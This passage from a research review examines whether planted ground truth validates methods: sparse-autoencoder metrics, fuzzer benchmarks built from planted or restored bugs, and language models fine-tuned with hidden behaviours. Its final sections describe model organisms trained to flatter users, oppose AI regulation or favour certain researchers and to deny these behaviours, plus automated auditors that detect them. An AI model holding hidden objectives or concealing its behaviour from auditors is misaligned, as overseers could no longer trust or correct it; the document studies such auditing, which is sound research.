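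Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR and considers sae-probes the most reliable metric tested. The metric has little noise and separates different SAEs well on a real model. The evidence that it tracks ground truth is indirect, because the correlations come from an artificial version of general sparse probing, not from the 113 datasets that distinguish sae-probes.

There is also little evidence on how SCR behaves with other kinds of data. Chanin changed how often or how strongly features fire and found that SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. But each altered dataset had only five trained SAEs. With five items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance could produce much of this variation.

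Chanin couldn't test automated interpretation or RAVEL against ground truth. Automated interpretation needs text that a language model can describe, but an invented feature such as feature 1,347 is a random direction with no meaning in English. RAVEL needs a real language model whose answers can change.

### Broken SAEs on a real model

All the metrics can still be run on deliberately broken SAEs. Chanin took another public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and made two damaged versions. One had shuffled decoder directions, so that each latent had some other latent's direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold chosen so that about as many latents fired as in the original.

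| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder didn't affect the first three metrics, because they use only the encoder. A good sae-probes score is therefore no evidence that the latents' directions are right, and researchers use those directions to edit a model's behaviour.

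SCR dropped to zero for both damaged SAEs. TPP fell by only about 1.5 standard deviations of its scores for the original SAE. A metric can evidently detect a broken SAE and still rank working ones poorly.

On sparse probing, random weights achieved about two-thirds of the original SAE's improvement over guessing, if guessing scores 0.5. With 16,384 latents to choose from, a few are likely to be related to any given concept by chance.

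### An assumption shared by the data and the method

SynthSAEBench generates its data with the formula x = Dᵀc + b, which has the same form as the SAE's reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Both describe an activation as a constant plus a sparse sum of fixed directions. The assumption that activations have this form is known as the linear representation hypothesis, and it is true of SynthSAEBench's data by construction.

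Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs are designed for this kind of data, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Lindner and colleagues similarly recommended treating tests on compiled transformers as a minimum requirement.

The argument is strong but not conclusive, because the artificial data could be harder than real activations in some respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features in SynthSAEBench-16k overlap more than trillions of features would in a large modern model, which has many more dimensions. They chose the overlap to resemble that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs also have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, and with so few latents, mixing several features in one latent lowers the training loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and argue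 that it is the problem SAE designers need to solve.

A failure on SynthSAEBench shows that an SAE can go wrong even when the linear hypothesis is true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis. Their results establish a problem with the SAEs and their training, but they don't rule out a problem with the hypothesis, since both could be at fault on a real model.

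A success would show that an SAE can recover sparse linear features with roughly this pattern of frequencies, hierarchy and overlap, but not that a language model's features have this form. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can describe. An SAE could split the circle into several latents that look unrelated, and a benchmark without circles wouldn't reveal the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to model. They suggest building datasets based on other hypotheses, including curved features.

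DSV checks a disassembler by reassembling its output. It has a related weakness because it relies partly on the disassembler it is testing, although this parallel is an inference.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best evidence that the benchmark is realistic is that it reproduces several patterns already seen with language models. In both the benchmark and language models, Matryoshka SAEs have relatively good latents despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs have relatively poor latents despite good reconstruction, and classifiers trained on labels beat SAEs. This is encouraging, but most of the evidence about latent quality in language models comes from measures such as those in SAEBench, two of which failed Chanin's later audit. Data with the wrong kind of features might also produce these patterns.

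The shared assumption matters less for some of the results about metrics. The oracle's low SCR score counts against SCR even if language models don't have linear features, because a sound metric shouldn't score an imperfect SAE above a perfect one on any data. Sparse probing's good correlation may not hold for a real model, because it depends on the data.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Another kind of test uses untrained networks. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the main copies, they drew each weight matrix at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained matrix. They used automated interpretation to score 100 latents from each SAE.

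For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's encoding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a repeated token had a different encoding each time. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score.

The likely explanation is that random networks preserve structure from the text. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where D holds the feature directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same strengths along new directions. A feature such as "this token is *Paris*" therefore survives. An SAE that finds this feature describes the activations correctly, but the feature comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues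 also found that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they do not determine which effect matters more.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained and random models with a simple measure of how widely each latent's firing was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents at every layer mostly fired on one or a few tokens.

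Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretation scores can't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. The scores of trained and random models differed more when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that interpretation scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. According to a comment on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers replied that the results were valid but that the particular interpretation method could partly explain them. The commenter wasn't very surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

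### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
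| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder was kept near its random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a judgment about SAEs.

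They also say that the partly random SAEs "match" trained ones, which is too strong. In 30 comparisons covering several models and layers, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance every time, and it did significantly better on sparse probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

The baselines are also only partly random. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn, and sparse probing uses only the encoder, so a good sparse probing score isn't surprising. When the decoder is kept "near" its random start, each latent's direction must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to the start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random direction, so this SAE could learn a good deal about any feature.

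Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the permitted range almost certainly excludes any given feature's exact direction, though it still allows a partial match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. RAVEL's score fell only to 0.681, so their conclusion about that metric doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit.

Partly random TopK SAEs also score about as well as trained ones on Gemma, so Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success on their artificial data to the simplified setup. But by their own argument, the metrics used on Gemma can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. The scores therefore don't establish whether TopK recovers more of Gemma's features than the other designs do.

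## Do tools that find planted bugs also find real ones?

Software security researchers plant bugs in programs to compare bug-finding tools. They can check these artificial tests by running the same tools on real bugs that have already been confirmed. Interpretability researchers have no check this direct, because they can't compare invented features with a language model's true ones.

Most of these tools are fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs to make it fail, usually by crashing. Many fuzzers start with a few valid files, change them at random, and keep any changed file that makes the program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach.

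### Why evaluators lack lists of bugs

Nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains, so a fuzzer's results don't show what it missed. Counting crashes doesn't help much, because one bug can cause many different crashes. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them.

Lists of known bugs are slow to build. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) cites a collection of 14 well-documented bugs that took about six months to put together. Published bugs also become less useful for testing over time, because developers may already have built their tools to find them. *LAVA* proposes planting thousands of new bugs automatically, each with an input known to trigger it.

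### How LAVA plants a bug

LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) edits a program's source code to add buffer overflows, errors in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for its data. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes in memory. It looks for bytes that the program has loaded but hardly uses, so that changing them is unlikely to alter the program's path.
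2. It looks for a place later in the same run where an extra value could cause a memory error, such as the address given to a function that copies data.
3. It adds code that brings the unused bytes to that place and applies them only if they equal a chosen number, known as a magic value.
4. It recompiles the program, writes the magic value into the input file, and keeps the bug only if the program now crashes.

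In Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues' example, a function receives three numbers from the input file: `a`, `b` and `n`. The value of `a` decides whether the function stops early, and `n` controls a loop, so changing either could alter the program's path. No branch depends on `b`, which makes it suitable for a trigger. In simplified form, the edit looks like this:

```
# Before
copy(to = dest, from = source, length = n)

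# After
copy(to = dest + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, from = source, length = n)
```

The comparison counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so for almost every input the program adds 0 to the address and works as before. If `b` has the magic value, which spells "lava" in ASCII, the program writes about 1.8 billion bytes past the intended address. A fuzzer that sets `b` at random has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the bug.

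Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues used this method to build LAVA-M, a set of 2,265 bugs in four small GNU utilities. They ran a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool for five hours each on every program. Symbolic execution describes a path through a program as a set of equations and solves them to find an input that follows that path. Together the tools found 41 bugs, or about 2%.

That figure depends heavily on one program, `who`, which contains 2,136 of the bugs. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. Many of the bugs in `who` cause a memory error at the same place as other bugs. The symbolic tool produced only one input for each place, so the test counted the other bugs there as misses.

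### When a tool solves the trigger

The form of a trigger strongly affects which tools can find the bug. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested this on an earlier set of 69 bugs, some of which could be triggered by a range of values. Their fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs that needed one exact value, but 79% of the 14 that any of about two million values could trigger. The symbolic tool found 8% of the first group and 21% of the second. They recommended using several kinds of trigger in a full evaluation, but every bug in LAVA-M needs one exact four-byte value.

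To check for this trigger, the program has to compare the input with the magic value, so the value usually appears in the binary as a constant. A short script can extract all the constants and give them to a fuzzer as a dictionary of values to try. Splitting the four-byte comparison into four single-byte ones also helps. A fuzzer can then detect each correct byte separately, so it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of 4.3 billion.

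In *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018), one of LAVA's creators tried both tricks on AFL, a widely used fuzzer. With a dictionary and one hour per program, AFL nearly solved three of the four programs. With dictionaries, split comparisons and a change of settings, it found 1,731 of the 2,136 bugs in `who` within 24 hours. Of the published tools, only Angora did better than AFL with a dictionary. These were single runs of tools that rely on chance, but the post concluded that LAVA-M had been too easy and had reached the end of its useful life.

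Angora had come close to a perfect score in under an hour per program. Its developers attributed this largely to gradient descent, which treats a condition as a function and adjusts the input step by step until the condition holds. Zeller, Just and Greshake (2019), in *When Results Are All That Matters*, examined Angora's public code and found that gradient descent contributed little on LAVA-M. Angora copied the magic value from the comparison into the input, which nearly always satisfied the condition on the first attempt. Random search did about as well when it started from the same copied value.

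The original experiment didn't reveal this for two reasons. Its gradient-descent code also copied magic values, so the comparison didn't isolate gradient descent. And the experiment started from inputs that AFL had already improved by random changes, which removed many of the conditions that random search could have solved. Angora's developers agreed that copying the value solves such conditions immediately, but argued that gradient descent helps with others. Zeller and colleagues considered that possible but unproven.

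Angora found the planted bugs, but its score was poor evidence for the idea it was supposed to support. Similarly, a method might do well on compiled transformers because each variable has its own axis rather than because of the technique its developers describe (this parallel is an inference).

Magic values matter outside LAVA-M, since many file formats use fixed markers. But a benchmark made entirely of them gives far too much weight to the skill of handling them. The GNU function-detection corpus had a related weakness, because many of its functions were copies.

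Researchers kept using LAVA-M anyway. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 26 used LAVA-M and 91 used no benchmark at all. Later papers often included LAVA-M only so that readers could compare results with earlier work.

### Eight fuzzers and 83 years of computing

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) is the largest direct study of whether planted bugs resemble real ones. The team, which included three of LAVA's creators, ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for a total of 733,000 processor-hours. Four targets were the LAVA-M programs, and the other 16 came from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that mostly used newer versions of LAVA. Most runs lasted 24 hours, but some lasted 7 or 28 days.

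The newer Rode0day bugs were only a little harder to find than the LAVA-M bugs. In the easier groups, bugs typically took about one minute to find in LAVA-M and four minutes in Rode0day. Harder Rode0day bugs took around three hours, which is still short for a fuzzing run.

Some of the newer triggers combine three values from the input, for example by requiring that

$$xy - z = C$$

where C is a constant chosen for that bug. The aim was to force tools to solve a harder equation. Several fuzzers got around this by setting x or y to 0, which leaves −z = C, a condition on a single value. On one such bug in the network tool `tcpdump`, Angora's median discovery time was about 100 seconds. Another fuzzer, QSYM, took more than two hours, and AFL took about three days.

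Dictionaries again made a large difference. In a set of 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. Whether AFL outperforms another fuzzer could therefore depend on whether it was given a dictionary, and Bundt and colleagues say most papers don't report this setting.

The fuzzer QSYM, which combines random changes to inputs with a form of symbolic execution, did best overall and found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 Rode0day targets. Another fuzzer, Angora, came first on two targets but produced no new inputs on four.

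The programs also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had publicly reported. None of the eight fuzzers found any of them, so the study can't show whether the tools that find the most planted bugs also find the most real ones.

The setup partly explains that zero. Most of the real bugs don't reliably crash a program unless it runs with AddressSanitizer, an error detector that stops the program when it misuses memory. Bundt and colleagues ran the programs without it because LAVA's bugs crash anyway. They could examine 17 of the `tcpdump` bugs using known triggering inputs. All 17 required command-line options that the tests didn't use, so no input file could have reached them. In a separate experiment they mention, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types.

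### Distance from familiar code

Bundt and colleagues also compared the locations of planted and real bugs. They defined a program's main path as the code transitions that fuzzers typically found within an hour. In three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one transition away from this path.

This happens because LAVA plants bugs along a run it has already observed, so a fuzzer that starts with a similar file often reaches the bug's location immediately and only has to find the input that triggers it. Planting bugs in code that no run has reached would avoid this, but LAVA would then have no triggering inputs to prove that the bugs are real.

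The real bugs were generally harder to reach than the planted ones. In the database SQLite, inputs that trigger 14 known bugs ran 10,454 basic blocks, and the fuzzers had never reached 3,507 of them. In `file`, the fuzzers missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks, but triggering two of the real bugs would have required passing through at least two functions off the main path.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much planted bugs differ from real bugs in general. Developers had fuzzed `file` for years and fixed what they found, so the remaining bugs were hard for fuzzers to find. Bundt and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the distance, but note that heavy testing is common for software where security matters. A newly written program may well have real bugs close to its main path.

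Bundt and colleagues advise against further use of LAVA-M and the easier Rode0day targets. For future planted bugs, they recommend placing them farther from familiar code and using conditions that resemble those of real bugs and that a dictionary can't solve. They also suggest using planted bugs to find out which kinds of condition defeat tools such as QSYM.

### Putting real bugs back

For *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) looked up fixes for reported bugs in seven widely used programs and libraries, then undid those fixes by hand in the latest versions. This gave them 118 bugs that real programmers had once made, including errors in image, PDF and encryption software.

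Each bug has a small added check that records when the fuzzer reaches it and when the fuzzer triggers it. The fuzzer reaches a bug when the program runs the faulty line, and triggers it when the values at that line would cause the fault. A fuzzer can trigger a bug without detecting it, since some faults don't cause a crash.

The check must not help the fuzzer find the bug. An ordinary `if` statement would have added a branch, which would have guided fuzzers that look for new branches towards the bug. Hazimeh and colleagues instead used arithmetic that creates no branch, though a tool that tracks data through memory might still detect the check.

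One of the bugs, in the image library libpng, shows how a real magic value can differ from LAVA's. The program crashes on a certain kind of colour image with a width of 0x55555555. It multiplies the width by the three colour channels to get 0xFFFFFFFF, then adds 1, which makes the 32-bit number wrap around to 0. It then divides by that zero. The width doesn't appear in the program, so a dictionary of the program's constants wouldn't contain it.

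Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers ten times on each target. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. They also ran the same fuzzers on LAVA-M, so the rankings can be compared. The table adds up the different bugs that each fuzzer triggered in the four LAVA-M programs over ten runs.

| Fuzzer | LAVA-M bugs | Results on Magma |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 936 | Similar to AFL on most programs, but best on libtiff |
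| Honggfuzz | 825 | Among the best in 24-hour runs |
| AFL | 5 | Similar to AFL++ on most programs |
| FairFuzz | 5 | Clearly worse on three programs |
| SymCC-AFL | 4 | Similar to AFL on most programs |
| MOPT-AFL | 3 | Among the best in 24-hour runs, and best in seven-day runs |
| AFLFast | 2 | Similar to AFL on most programs |

LAVA-M would have been a poor guide for choosing a fuzzer for Magma's programs. Honggfuzz did well on both benchmarks, but the other LAVA-M results were misleading: AFL++ found far more bugs than AFL, and MOPT-AFL found almost none. Hazimeh and colleagues attribute the LAVA-M results to magic-value detection, which AFL++ and Honggfuzz have. LAVA-M's labels may also be incomplete, because AFL++ triggered 48 bugs in `base64`, where LAVA-M lists only 44.

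MOPT-AFL's results also weaken Thurnherr and Scheurer's argument, made for compiled transformers, that a tool which fails an easy test can't be good at a harder one. A test that is easy for tools with one particular skill can be almost impossible for good tools without it. Applying MOPT-AFL's results to their argument is an inference.

Only 54 of Magma's 118 bugs came with an input proving that they can be triggered, so some of the others may be impossible to trigger in the current code. Fuzzers often supply new triggering inputs, which could bias the set of proven bugs towards those that fuzzers can find. Developers could also tune their tools to Magma's fixed list of bugs, although Hazimeh and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others can add more.

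Researchers still use Magma. *AIJon* (2026) uses it to test whether notes that a language model adds to a program's code can guide a fuzzer to bugs. With the notes, the fuzzer found 16 bugs faster than AFL++ alone and 18 more slowly. This mixed result would be hard to see without a list of individual bugs.

### Making many small changes

Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, object that any list of past bugs is biased. If developers used the fuzzer AFL while writing a program, they will already have removed the bugs it finds easily. Those bugs never appear in public reports, so a benchmark built from them underrates AFL.

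Their alternative, mutation analysis, makes every possible small change of certain kinds throughout a program. Take a line that checks whether a message fits in memory:

```
if (len < MAX_BUF_LEN)
```

Görz and colleagues produced 141,278 small changes, called mutations, in seven test programs. They used 31 kinds of change, some based on common security errors. For example, one mutation replaces `<` with `>=`, and another adds 16 to a limit. A fuzzer detects a mutation by producing an input that crashes the changed program but not the original.

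Fuzzing every changed program separately would take far too long, so Görz and colleagues first fuzzed the original program for 48 hours and tried the resulting inputs on the mutations. They then fuzzed the remaining mutations for an hour each, combining those unlikely to interfere with one another. Testing one fuzzer still took about four years of processor time.

AFL++ detected 8.8% of the mutations, Honggfuzz 8.7%, AFL 8.4% and libFuzzer 7.5%. AFL++ ran only 30.9% of the changed code, and many changes don't make a program crash, so these figures don't show that the fuzzers missed nine out of ten serious bugs. Görz and colleagues examined 100 mutations that survived a further 24 hours of fuzzing. They judged that 11 had no effect, 5 might cause a crash, and 84 changed behaviour in ways that a crash was unlikely to reveal.

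To compare its mutations with real bugs, the study examined 100 recently reported vulnerabilities. In 71 cases, one of the mutations would have put the vulnerability back into the repaired program. Some of these mutations also break something else, for example by reversing a safety check so that the program rejects valid inputs. Small changes can therefore recreate many real faults, but this doesn't show that a fuzzer's mutation score predicts how many real faults it will find.

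Görz and colleagues report that their ranking largely agrees with earlier benchmarks, including Magma, because AFL++ beats AFL and libFuzzer. The agreement with Magma is weaker than this suggests, since AFL++ and AFL performed similarly on most programs in Hazimeh and colleagues' experiments. The gap between AFL++ and AFL in the mutation scores is also small, at 0.4 points.

### The case for planted bugs

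Planted bugs have practical advantages over real ones. LAVA can add a bug to the `file` program in about 15 seconds, so researchers can replace a benchmark once tools have adapted to it. Each bug has a known trigger, so researchers can confirm that it exists. Because researchers know how many bugs they planted, they can also measure how many a tool missed.

False alarms are harder to measure. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) presents a test in which language models look for vulnerabilities planted in public code. The scoring assumes that the original code had no vulnerabilities, so a model that finds a real one loses points. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had a related problem with LAVA, which sometimes added bugs by accident. They had to remove these and repeat their tests. *Beyond Single Bugs* also warns that planting can leave traces, such as a sudden change in coding style, that a model could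 learn to recognize.

Despite their advantages, planted bugs are a sound basis for choosing tools only if results on them predict success on real bugs. The same condition applies to behaviours planted in language models. To check it for bugs, researchers need to run the same tools with the same settings on both kinds and compare the rankings. At least some of the tools must be able to find some of the real bugs, or every tool will score zero on them, as in Bundt and colleagues' study. Ideally, the tools' developers wouldn't have seen either set of bugs.

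A strong correlation with real bug counts may not be enough for choosing between two good fuzzers, because that requires ranking them correctly. *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026) describes a study by Böhme and colleagues of another substitute for real bugs, code coverage, which is the amount of code that a fuzzer runs. Coverage was strongly correlated with bug counts, but the two measures didn't strongly agree on which fuzzers were best.

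DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for automated security systems, scored them on both planted and real bugs. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), experts planted bugs by hand in real projects such as OpenSSL, and the systems also earned points for finding previously unknown real bugs. Comparing each system's results on the two kinds would directly test whether success at finding planted bugs predicts success at finding real ones, provided the systems found enough real bugs to rank them.

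Another option is to score tools on a task where researchers can check every answer. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose a branch deep inside a real program and ask a language model for an input that reaches it. Running the program shows whether the input reaches the branch, so the score doesn't depend on a list of bugs. But an input can reach buggy code without triggering the bug. In Magma's 24-hour runs, the fuzzers reached 31 bugs that none of them triggered.

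## Do planted behaviours stand in for ones that arise in training?

When LAVA plants a bug, researchers know where it is in the source code and which input triggers it. They know less about a behaviour they plant in a language model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data. They know what they trained the model to do and can check that it does it, but fine-tuning doesn't show them which components produce the behaviour, so they have no label for the mechanism. When researchers impose a circuit during training, they have labels for both the behaviour and the mechanism.

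Researchers often call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 model organisms from Gemma-2-2B. Each model answers yes-or-no questions according to a hidden rule. Each input lists ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule depends on one to four of them. In a scenario about supervising an AI system, the answer might be yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

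Zhong and colleagues know exactly which facts determine each answer, but they don't claim that the model stores the rule as they wrote it. One network might read the oversight level and the logging setting with a single attention head and another with two, but both would have the same label. This kind of test can show that a method picks out the right facts, but not that it describes the computation correctly.

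### Triggers in image classifiers

Early tests of this kind used image classifiers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in one classifier. For example, a smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog", and a fork often made it label the picture "cicada". They then used nine methods to generate pictures of whatever the network associated with each wrong label. Ten separate groups of 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Nine of the groups each saw pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine.

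Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people using even the best single methods identified the right trigger less than half the time. No method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so real faults may be much harder to find.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images in which an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, always accompanied one class. They then checked whether a network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the answers switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. Networks whose answers switched less than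 10% of the time served as negative controls.

Some methods that highlight important parts of an image indicated that the control networks relied on the cue too. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people who hadn't been told what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanations and concludes that some may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

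### From human teams to automated investigators

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques used in the study, and reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

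Sparse autoencoders can help people find a planted objective, but success with several techniques doesn't show how much each one helped. To measure the autoencoders' contribution, the same people would have to search again without them, and by then they would know the objective.

AuditBench avoids this problem by using an automated investigator, which can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One model flatters its users, another criticizes AI regulation when asked about specific laws, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

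- Transcripts: they trained the model on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour.
- Documents: they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues.

They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, again using one of two methods. One method used only examples of good answers, and the other (KTO) also used examples of confessions to avoid. Applying all four combinations of training methods to each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

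The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times for each model and tool. With conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts and collected the responses, without looking inside the network. The most successful of these, at 58.0%, had the model being tested continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

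Tools that use the model's activations helped on only one of the four groups. The table shows how the average success rate with five such tools differed from the rate with conversation alone.

| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess with | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
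| Transcripts | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the investigator. One tool pushed a model's activations towards honesty, and the model then often claimed to have faults it didn't. With this tool, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average but helped in particular cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 when another language model wrote prompts for it. The autoencoder would have looked much more valuable if Sheshadri and colleagues had compared it only with conversation.

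The scoring is generous because the investigator submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, with no penalty for false alarms. The labels may also be incomplete, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove undesirable habits that Llama already had. An investigator that reported one of those habits would get no credit for a real finding.

### What narrow training leaves behind

Raw text completion succeeded most often on models trained with documents. Its success rate reached 86.6% on those that had learned not to confess from good examples only. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may write another one when given raw text to continue. The investigator would then find the behaviour by recovering the training material.

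Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such material also leaves traces in a model's activations. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference in the residual stream halfway through the network:

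$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\Big)$$

Here N is the number of texts, and h_j(x_i) is the activation at position j of text i, in the fine-tuned model (ft) or the original one (base). To interpret the result, Minder and colleagues converted it into a list of related words. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests.

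One of the 33 models developed a preference for cats after being trained only on lists of numbers. The words for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the difference was added, its joke about a barista and a physicist gained a mention of a "cozy cat coffee". Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues gave this information to an investigator based on GPT-5. Another language model graded the investigator's descriptions of the fine-tuning on a scale of 1 to 5.

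| Information available | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the model | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

For many of the models, the investigator could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the topic of the training data, so the 91% figure mainly shows that the topic is easy to recover. The details of what the models had learned were harder to find.

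Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by becoming slightly more inclined towards cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction of the trace with the original model's. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

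A simplified picture, which isn't taken from their paper, shows how a detector could pick up this trace and miss the behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activations on a text x by

$$h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) = t + c(x)\,b$$

where t is a trace that is the same for every text, b is the change that produces the behaviour, and c(x) is how strongly the text calls for that behaviour. On unrelated text c(x) is close to zero, so the average difference is close to t. A method that reads this average can name the topic without any information about b. If the same behaviour arose from broad training, t might be close to zero, and the method would find nothing even if b were just as large.

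Researchers could check for this by fine-tuning another model on accurate documents about baking. If a detector gave the same result for this model as for one trained on false baking advice, it would be detecting the topic.

Some evidence suggests that the trace is specific to narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant. They also weakened the trace by adding ordinary web text to the 40,000 planted documents. Even 4,000 ordinary texts weakened it substantially, and with 40,000 the investigator no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting. The added text also weakened the planted false beliefs in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less in the other two models.

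### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

If a detector responds to how researchers planted a behaviour, its score should change with the planting method even when the behaviour stays the same. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the military comes up. They trained 61 small models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often.

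In one version, they added the quirk to the data for the stage of the model's original training where it learns to prefer some answers to others. This is closer to how a behaviour might arise during development. They also trained new models on answers from models that already had a quirk.

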